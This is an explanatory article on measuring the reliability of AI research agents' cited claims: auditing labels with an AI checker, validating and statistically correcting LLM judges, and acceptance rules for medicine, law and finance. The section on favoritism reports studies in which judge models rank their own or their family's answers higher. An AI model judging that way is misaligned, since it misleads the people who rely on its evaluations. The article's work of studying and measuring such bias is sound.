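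Adding a second expert may not help much. In a pilot, a second grader with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Some claims took hours to check, and graders' attention declined over long sessions.

### Letting a checker challenge the labels

*DeepFact*'s remedy is called Audit-then-Score. An AI checker reviews the labeled claims and, when its verdict differs from a label, submits the verdict with evidence. An auditor compares the explanations for the label and the verdict, and changes the label only if the checker's explanation is stronger. The team then scores the checker against the revised labels.

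The same specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, without being told how good the checkers were.

| Round | Checker | Known-answer claims labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% (86% elsewhere in the paper) |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The paper also reports how the specialists responded to a checker, with totals that match the first round. On 40 claims the checker was right and the specialist was wrong, and the specialists corrected 32 of those labels. On 23 claims the specialist was right and the checker was wrong, and the specialists were misled on 4. Both were wrong on the remaining 16 errors, and none of those labels improved. An audit starts only when the checker and the label disagree, so it can't catch a mistake they share.

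*DeepFact* concludes that experts work better as auditors than as one-shot labelers. The results fit that, but the study had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without a checker's help. The specialists saw the same claims up to four times, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

On the test set, the first round of labeling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits together took the other 34.5%. Auditing every disagreement may not be necessary. When the team replayed the process with a random three-quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.2% when they used a quarter.

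### The risk that labels drift

Every revision starts with a checker's objection, so over time the labels may come to reflect that checker's searching and reasoning habits. Its score would then rise even if it hadn't become more accurate. The *DeepFact* team acknowledges this risk and proposes several safeguards:

- Hidden known-answer claims show whether the labels are getting worse.
- Experts audit the labels again once revisions have changed more than about 5% of them, or roughly 47 of the benchmark's 944 claims.
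- Each version of the labels has a number and a public list of changes, so researchers can compare checkers on the same version.

The team also tried changing a label only when a human and an AI auditor agreed. This rule raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second round but lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, because it blocked some good revisions.

These safeguards help, but they are weak at detecting labels that have become too strict, because only 23 of the known-answer claims are sound. DeepFact-Eval also helped revise the labels on which it later scored 83.4%. GPT-Researcher, a rival that scored 69.1%, hadn't proposed any revisions, so part of the gap could be due to drift. Drift probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the known-answer claims, whose correct answers were fixed.

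Reviewing only the disagreements also favors the checker, because its score can rise but not fall. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6% of the labels. After reviewing the 29 disagreements, the team raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7%. They didn't review the 159 agreements, and in some of those both DeepFact-Eval and the label could be wrong. A tester should therefore audit a random sample of agreements too.

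### Validating a judge

A tester can combine these lessons into a procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of claims from the reports under test and mix in known-answer claims, both sound and altered.
2. Have two people who know the subject grade the sample separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the agent.
3. Show them the judge's evidence where it disagrees with them, along with a random sample of agreements, and let them revise their grades. Keep both sets of grades.
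4. Calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each type of error.
5. Have a second judge, from another developer, grade the same claims.
6. Test whether either judge favors agents from its own model family.

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it approves. Overall agreement with human graders is less informative. If 10% of claims are wrong, a judge that approves everything agrees with accurate graders 90% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

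A single sensitivity figure can hide large differences between error types, as in this invented example.

| Error type | Errors found by people | Flagged by the judge | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Overstatement | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Both | 100 | 80 | 80% |

If a new version of the agent makes 20 unsupported claims for every 80 overstatements, the judge's overall sensitivity falls to 70%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The 65% estimate is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, because it is based on only 40 errors. If the judge gives a separate verdict for each error type, each type also needs its own specificity estimate.

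The second judge helps show where people should look more closely. It can also show how much the result depends on the choice of judge. In ShoppingComp, that choice changed the percentages considerably. But two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace the human sample.

### Testing for favoritism

A judge model may favor text written by itself or a related model. To measure this, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without knowing who wrote them. The researchers calculated

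bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

so an answer that the others placed fourth on average and its own model placed third would have a bias of 1. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't look biased merely because it writes well.

All eight judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this problem, since revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places.

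Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied favoritism within four families of open-weight models and showed how easily a test can confuse favoritism with quality. If the test compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen looks strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all. But Qwen also wrote the strongest answers overall, and Yi the weakest.

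The researchers instead compared how different judges treated answers from the same model family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 points. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human preferences didn't reduce the effect, although the two human graders agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

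They also found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that compares two reports should therefore do so in both orders.

Both studies asked judges to choose between whole answers. The bias may be smaller when a judge only has to decide whether a shop's page lists a weight of 2.6 kg, but neither study tested this. A tester can check for the bias by having judges from two companies grade the same claims from both companies' agents.

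| | Agent A's claims flagged | Agent B's claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge from company A | 14% | 22% |
| Judge from company B | 20% | 20% |

Company A's judge has a flag rate 6 percentage points lower than the other judge's on Agent A's claims, but 2 points higher on Agent B's. These gaps differ by 8 points. That difference can't come from one agent making more errors or from one judge being stricter overall, because subtracting one gap from the other cancels both effects. The difference alone isn't enough to identify which judge is biased, so people have to grade the claims on which the two disagree. The 8-point difference could also arise because the agents make different kinds of errors and one judge is better at catching one kind.

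### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) are known, the tester can correct the judge's error rate. If t is the true share of claims with errors, the share that the judge flags is

p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

The first part is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for t gives

t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to work published in 1978. If a judge flags 20% of claims, catches 80% of real errors and clears 90% of sound claims, the estimated true rate is

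(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 14.3%

For 2,000 claims, the estimated numbers are:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 229 | 57 | 286 |
| Sound claims | 171 | 1,543 | 1,714 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

The judge misses 57 errors but raises 171 false alarms, so the raw rate is too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when one claim in three is wrong. If 60% of claims were wrong, the judge would flag only 52%.

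*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the judge does better than random guessing. In this example, the judge must flag a larger share of errors than of sound claims. A corrected rate below zero is another warning sign, because it means the judge flagged fewer claims than its measured false-alarm rate alone would produce.

Testers can also get the sensitivity wrong if they grade equal numbers of flagged and cleared claims and don't weight the results. Suppose they grade 100 of each and find 57 errors among the flagged claims and 4 among the cleared ones. Sensitivity would appear to be 57/61, or 93%. But if each flagged claim in the sample represents 4 claims and each cleared one represents 16, the correct estimate is 228/(228 + 64), or 78%.

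### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the human-graded sample as in the rest of the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this limitation. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The researchers measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% on 164 human-labeled pairs, then used these figures to correct the judge's results for 65,704 pairs.

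Reusing one human-graded sample for several agents is riskier. Suppose the judge flags 20% of Agent A's claims and 17% of Agent B's. Applying the same correction to both gives error rates of 14.3% and 10%, so B looks better. But if B's errors are mostly overstatements, and the judge catches only 60% of those, B's true rate is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 14%, which is practically the same as A's.

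*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which sharing a correction between models led to a confident choice of the wrong one. The paper measures a judge's quality as J = Se + Sp − 1, which the correction formula divides by. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 when it judged Gemma 3's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error by about 11. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction between them.

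Another method, PPI++, starts from the human grades and uses the judge's verdicts to adjust them. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was weak. Lee and colleagues object that related methods become biased if the human-graded sample has a different error rate from the reports under test. Both can be right, because the methods suit different samples. PPI++ suits a fresh random sample from the reports under test, while Rogan–Gladen can reuse an older sample with a different error rate, provided the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets of reports.

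### Why 2,000 claims can carry the information of 408

Claims in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. If an agent misreads the page on the V3, for example, several claims about the V3 may be wrong. So 40 claims from one report contain less information about the error rate than 40 claims from different reports.

With k claims per report and a within-report correlation of ρ, the number of independent claims that would give the same precision is

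n_eff = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 50 reports of 40 claims and a correlation of 0.1, this is 2,000/4.9, or about 408. If the judge flags 20% of claims, the 95% margin of error for that raw rate is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 408) = ±3.9 percentage points

Treating all 2,000 claims as independent would give ±1.8, making the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

| Reports | Claims per report | All claims | Equivalent independent claims | Margin |
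|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 | ±3.9 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 690 | ±3.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,053 | ±2.4 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 | 489 | ±3.5 |

Spreading the original 2,000 claims over more reports makes the estimated error rate much more precise, while checking ten times as many claims in the same 50 reports barely improves it. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and testers should estimate it from their own data. If they ran each question several times, they should group the claims by question, because reports that answer the same question may share errors.

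With a bootstrap, the tester doesn't have to choose a correlation. The tester repeatedly draws whole reports at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *DeepFact* did this 20,000 times with its 15 reports and found that DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points, with an interval from 7.4 to 23.3. The interval is wide for 621 claims, and it doesn't show how much the lead would change with different specialists.

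### Adding the judge's uncertainty

The corrected rate of 14.3% is less precise than the raw 20%. Dividing by 0.7 widens the margin from ±3.9 to ±5.5 points, even if sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. Because people estimate them from a limited sample, the tester has to add that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance, rewritten for errors, is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

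where n is the equivalent number of independent claims, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty claims in the human-graded sample. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. A random sample of 200 claims would contain about 171 sound claims and 29 errors, which gives a margin of ±8.4 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6% to 23%. Lee and colleagues also make a small-sample adjustment, which this calculation leaves out.

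The tester could instead ignore the judge and calculate the error rate from the 200 human grades alone. With four claims from each of the 50 reports, the margin would be about ±5.5 points, compared with ±8.4 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, using the human grades alone would also have been more precise than correcting any of the seven judges they examined. On an easier benchmark, the correction did better than the human grades alone, even with the small model GPT-4.1-mini as judge.

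A weak judge can still help find errors to fix, but it may do little to improve the estimate of the error rate. PPI++ is worth trying in this case because it uses the human grades directly and gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

### What to publish with an error rate

A published rate should state what the tester counted (claims, citations or whole reports) and the denominator, which can change the result as much as the choice of agent. It should name the judge model and its version, and give its instructions, sensitivity and specificity. It also needs the date of the test and a confidence interval that allows for claims from the same report. For example:

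> In 50 reports produced by Agent A on October 5, 2026, the cited page didn't fully support an estimated 14% of the 2,000 cited claims (95% interval: 6% to 23%). Judge B, version 2, flagged 20% of the claims. We corrected this figure using 200 claims graded by people, on which the judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

If people later revise the labels, the tester should publish the version number and rescore the saved reports. Otherwise, a change in the labels could look like an improvement in the agent.

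## Deciding whether a report is reliable enough for medicine, law or finance

A doctor can't judge from a 14% error rate whether a report is safe to use, because the rate counts every error equally. One report on a drug might give the wrong year for six trials and do no harm. Another might contain a single error, a dose of 50 mg where the source has 5 mg, and put a patient in hospital. Lawyers have the same problem, since a wrong filing deadline can lose a case, while a wrong date for an old judgment usually changes nothing.

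### Weighting errors by consequence

A tester can weight each error by the harm it could do. In this invented example, people checked 1,000 claims from each of two agents.

| Severity | Example | Weight | Agent A's errors | Agent B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong year for a trial | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Serious | Benefit of a drug doubled | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Critical | Tenfold overdose | 100 | 0 | 3 |
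| All errors | | | 63 | 28 |
| Weighted total | | | 90 | 370 |

Agent B makes fewer than half as many errors, but its weighted total is about four times as high.

The weights are matters of judgment, and they can decide the result. If a critical error counted the same as a serious one, the totals would be 90 and 100, almost a tie. The tester should therefore publish the counts next to the total. A separate limit on the worst errors is safer than any weight, because with weights alone an agent could offset one overdose with 100 fewer mistakes about dates.

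Severity also depends on who will use the report. A hospital pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but a patient might not. Experts in the field should define the severity levels, with examples, before anyone sees the results.

### Setting the acceptance rule before the test

An acceptance rule states which test result would make an agent good enough for a particular job. A tester who writes the rule after the test will be tempted to set the passing score just below the agent's score.

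To choose the line, it helps to work out what an error rate per claim means for a whole report. Suppose a report has 40 important claims, each with a 2% chance of a serious error. If the errors are independent, the chance that the report has none is

0.98⁴⁰ = 45%

so more than half of the reports would contain at least one serious error. For 95% of reports to be free of them, the rate per claim would have to be about 0.13%, or one in 780.

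In practice, errors tend to cluster, which raises the share of clean reports but doesn't change the average number of errors per report. If the 40 claims came in ten groups of four that were always right or wrong together, 82% of reports would be clean (0.98¹⁰), and each of the others would have at least four serious errors.

The second calculation concerns a test that finds nothing wrong. If none of n independently sampled claims contains a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is

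1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. For 150 claims it is about 2%. A perfect result on 150 claims therefore can't rule out the 2% rate at which more than half of reports contain a serious error. Getting the bound down to 0.13% would take about 2,340 claims without one.

Testing whole reports takes about as much work as testing individual claims and needs fewer assumptions. If 59 randomly chosen reports contain no serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 5% of such reports have one. At 40 important claims per report, the tester has to check 2,360 claims, but doesn't have to assume that errors within a report are independent. If the tester allows one faulty report, the same confidence requires 93 reports.

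A rule for drug summaries might read:

> We will use Agent A if 59 reports on randomly chosen requests contain no critical or serious error, and if minor errors affect fewer than 5% of claims. We will test each new version once.

Companies update their agents often, and each new version they test is another chance for an unreliable agent to pass by luck. An agent with serious errors in 5% of its reports has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-report test. If the tester tries ten versions with the same error rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%.

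These calculations also assume that the checkers find every serious error. If they find only 60%, the 2% bound for 150 claims becomes about 3.3%.

### DRACO and its penalties for dangerous advice

*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, accounts for the severity of errors in its scores. Perplexity sampled 1,000 real requests to its research agent from September and October 2025 in which users had seemed unhappy with an answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific and usually broader, and the team kept 100 of them as tasks, covering ten fields. Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, helped write the rubrics, which have about 39 criteria per task.

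Each criterion has a weight. A correct fact earns at most 20 points, while a dangerous medical recommendation can cost 500. Outside medicine, penalties typically run from 10 to 25 points. The score for a report is

max(0, min(1, sum of the weights of all criteria met / sum of the positive weights))

where "meeting" a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes. The benchmark also gives an unweighted pass rate, and the two can diverge sharply. An average medical task has about 34 criteria. A report that did everything right except for one dangerous recommendation would have a pass rate of 97%. Its score would be zero if the penalty was 500 and the positive weights came to no more than that.

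Because a score can't go below zero, a dangerous report counts the same as a useless one, and nine perfect reports and one dangerous one average 90%. An acceptance rule for medicine would need to count the reports that incurred a severe penalty.

The table shows average scores, in percent, for four of the seven systems tested.

| | Perplexity's agent | Claude Opus 4.6 with search | Gemini's agent | OpenAI's agent (o3) |
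|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 90.2 | 88.6 | 83.5 | 66.7 |
| Medicine | 80.5 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Finance | 71.0 | 48.5 | 49.4 | 42.1 |
| Shopping | 64.7 | 51.9 | 53.8 | 44.7 |
| All ten fields | 70.5 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 52.1 |
| Factual accuracy | 67.9 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 51.4 |
| Citation quality | 64.6 | 56.2 | 51.5 | 45.8 |

Nearly all the criteria for factual accuracy award points for facts that the experts expected, so leaving a fact out lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. The best score, about 68%, therefore doesn't mean that 32% of the claims were false. Only 0.4 of the 20.5 factual criteria in an average task penalize an error, so an invented dose that no expert foresaw might not lower the score at all. The best score for citation quality was about 65%, but that score mainly rewards citing suitable primary sources and doesn't test every claim against the page cited for it.

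Perplexity built the benchmark and came first in it. Parts of the design made it harder for the company to score well, since the tasks came from its own unhappy users and its experts revised any task on which its agent scored above 90%. But Perplexity chose the judge model and its rivals' settings, and Claude ran without Anthropic's research mode.

The top four systems ranked in the same order under judge models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single judge. The scores are much less stable. Perplexity's reports scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, so a rule that required 60% would accept or reject the agent depending on the judge. Results for single fields are even less reliable, because each field has only about ten tasks on average. All the systems date from early 2026 or before.

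### Investment reports

In finance, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents with professional analysts. The researchers, who work at JPMorganChase, collected 100 reports by analysts at two firms on 25 large US companies. They asked four agents to write reports on the same companies in each firm's format. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and other OpenAI models compared them with the cited pages.

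The paper says that 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. Its own results are mostly worse than that.

| Agent | Unverified claims, first firm's format | Unverified claims, second firm's format |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o3) | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| Perplexity | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.4% | 55.0% |
| Grok 4 | 46.8% | 59.4% |

These figures combine claims that the cited page didn't support with claims whose link was too general, changeable or inaccessible to check. For Gemini in the second format, claims with uncheckable links made up 43 of the 55 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to rely on a report has to treat both kinds of claim as unverified, but they need different fixes.

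In one example, an agent wrote that the UK's competition regulator had accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. The government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. This error is minor in a paragraph of company history, but it could be serious for an investor who wanted to know whether the case was still open when Amazon published its results.

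A citation check would miss some of the errors. One report based its valuation on revenue growth of 8% a year, but its own table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, which is 9.9% a year. Another assumed operating margins of 32–34% but forecast margins above 35%. A checker has to recalculate figures like these, because a valuation can be badly wrong even if every input has a sound source.

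An acceptance rule also needs a fair comparison with human work, since people make mistakes too. Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the first firm's human-written reports against the web. It confirmed 76% of the claims, couldn't verify 19% and marked 5% as errors, though some of the marked errors came from rounding or conflicting sources. These figures aren't directly comparable with the agents' because the analysts' reports often had no citations and the model could use any page it found.

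The paper also tests whether the reports' stock recommendations came true, but the results are too uncertain to support an investment decision. Its tables give two different figures for the same agent, format and period. In one table, OpenAI's agent correctly predicted the direction of the share price after six months 77% of the time, and in the other, 67%. The researchers also generated the reports after the outcomes were known and relied on instructions to keep the agents from using later information.

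### Medical answers

The largest study of source support in medicine is an older one, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It introduced a checking system called SourceCheckup and used it to test seven language models on 800 common medical questions, covering 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, weren't fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors' independent assessments supported these findings.

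The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. About half of GPT-4o's answers were fully supported, so unless most had only two statements, some must have had several unsupported statements and others none.

These rates give every unsupported claim the same weight, so missing support for "drink plenty of water" counts the same as missing support for a drug dose, where an error is more dangerous. A test of accuracy is closer to what a doctor needs. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, each system was asked 130 neurology questions four times each, and specialists compared the answers with clinical guidelines.

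| System | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no sources | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o with supplied documents | 87% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 with web search | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Supplying the documents cut GPT-4o's wrong answers by about two-thirds. The web search result came from a different model, so the table doesn't show that searching is worse than using chosen documents. Even a 4% rate of wrong answers would be too high for many clinical uses if some of those answers were dangerous.

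A specialist tool isn't automatically safer. A study in *Nature Medicine* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, two products that draw only on clinical sources. The general models did better on a test that included 500 exam questions and 500 clinical scenarios, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. OpenEvidence, which has an interest in the result, accused the researchers of bias and methodological failings. Its objection to exam questions would be reasonable if doctors mostly ask the tools something else. A hospital can check this by testing the tools on its own doctors' questions.

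All of this evidence concerns fairly short answers. *DeepER-Med* notes that researchers haven't yet examined enough how medical research agents perform in real use.

### Consumer questions about money, law and health

People without expert training ask AI tools about these subjects too. The consumer organization Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults, and 19% said they always or often rely on AI for medical advice, 17% for financial advice and 12% for legal advice. In September 2025, Which? put 40 common questions to six AI tools. Its experts, including some from its money and legal helplines, graded 228 answers.

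Perplexity scored highest with 71%, followed by Google's AI Overviews (70%), Gemini (69%), Copilot (68%), ChatGPT (64%) and Meta AI (55%). The scores combine accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so 71% doesn't mean that 29% of the answers were wrong. The individual mistakes tell more about the possible harm:

- Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false premise and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.
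- Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI wrote that customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty. The right applies only to providers that have signed a voluntary code.
- Gemini advised withholding money from a builder after a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract.
- Meta AI advised against using vaping to quit smoking, contrary to the National Health Service's recommendations.

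The broadband error is an overstatement of scope that could cost a reader an exit fee. Laughlin also reports in *Can you trust AI?* that the tools often missed legal differences between parts of the UK and seldom advised consulting a professional on legal and financial questions.

In a later test of free chatbots on 15 personal finance questions, Which? scored accuracy separately. Accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and two other tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Google objected that 15 questions aren't a representative sample, and OpenAI said its own test with search switched on gave different results. Perplexity came first in the earlier test but tied for last in this one. That supports Google's point about small samples, though the criteria and questions also changed.

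Three of the tools gave American information to a British user who asked about travel insurance without mentioning a country. Such an answer could pass a citation check in full. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) distinguishes between whether a health source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation. The insurance answers failed on the third point, and noticing that kind of failure usually takes someone who knows the reader's circumstances.

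Which? tested chatbots and search summaries, and DRACO tested general research systems on law tasks. Neither covers the specialist tools lawyers use to search case law, so a law firm would have to test those separately.

### What human review catches

Companies often answer worries about errors by promising that a person will check the report, but how much this helps depends on how the person checks it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, family doctors in the US and the Netherlands described checking answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading them, or asking the model further questions. Some also looked at whether the sources were reliable. People who check this way will catch an answer that looks odd, but they are much less likely to catch a plausible figure with a link to a good journal that doesn't contain it. Peng and Feng suggest that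 when checking takes effort, people may even treat a citation as a signal to stop checking.

Reviewers also need to know the subject. *Deep Research Agents* describes a test in which OpenAI's agent wrote a medical literature review that non-experts could hardly distinguish from a human one. But expertise isn't enough, since unassisted specialists in *DeepFact* missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

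A reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors still makes a large difference. The table continues the example of 40 important claims, each with a 2% chance of a serious error.

| Review | Serious errors caught | Reports with none left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45% |
| One reviewer | 60% | 73% |
| Two independent reviewers | 84% | 88% |
| One very thorough reviewer | 90% | 92% |

To reach 95%, review would have to catch about 94% of the errors. The row for two reviewers is probably optimistic, because the second reviewer may defer to the first, as in *DeepFact*'s pilot.

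Spot checks are a poor way to decide whether a single report is reliable enough. If one of a report's 100 claims is dangerous, a random check of ten claims has a 10% chance of including it. A reviewer should check every claim that could cause serious harm and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer also has to look for omissions, such as a drug interaction.

The person who asks the question can introduce errors too. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, clinicians used Perplexity to help interpret 113 brain scans. The tool's answers contained invented statements in 11.5% of cases, and the clinicians' questions contained inaccurate information in 9.2%. A reviewer who sees only the report may not notice that it answers the wrong question.

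### When checking takes longer than doing the work

Thorough review is expensive. Haque and colleagues found that grading the quality of one investment report took each expert roughly tens of hours. Checking claims is narrower work, and its total cost is easy to estimate:

total time = a + k × (c + p × f)

where a is the time needed to run the agent and read its report, k is the number of claims checked, c is the time to check one, p is the share that fail, and f is the time to fix a failure.

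Suppose a lawyer needs six hours to research and write a memo unaided. An agent's version has 100 claims and takes an hour to request and read. Checking a claim takes 5 minutes, 10% of claims fail, and each failure takes 15 minutes to fix, so checking and fixing take an average of 6.5 minutes per claim.

| What the lawyer checks | Total time | Compared with six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 hour | 5 hours saved |
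| The 40 important claims | 5 hours 20 minutes | 40 minutes saved |
| All 100 claims | 11 hours 50 minutes | 5 hours 50 minutes lost |

The saving disappears at about 46 claims. Checking only the important claims still leaves about six faulty ones among the other 60, if those fail at the same rate, so the lawyer has to be confident that none of them could do serious damage. The comparison also assumes that the lawyer's own memo would need no checking, which favors the lawyer's memo.

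The time to check a claim matters most in this calculation. If the agent supplied the exact passage behind each claim and this cut checking from 5 minutes per claim to 1, the lawyer could check all 100 claims and finish in 5 hours 10 minutes. Without those passages, an agent may be more useful for finding relevant cases, which the lawyer would then read before writing the memo.
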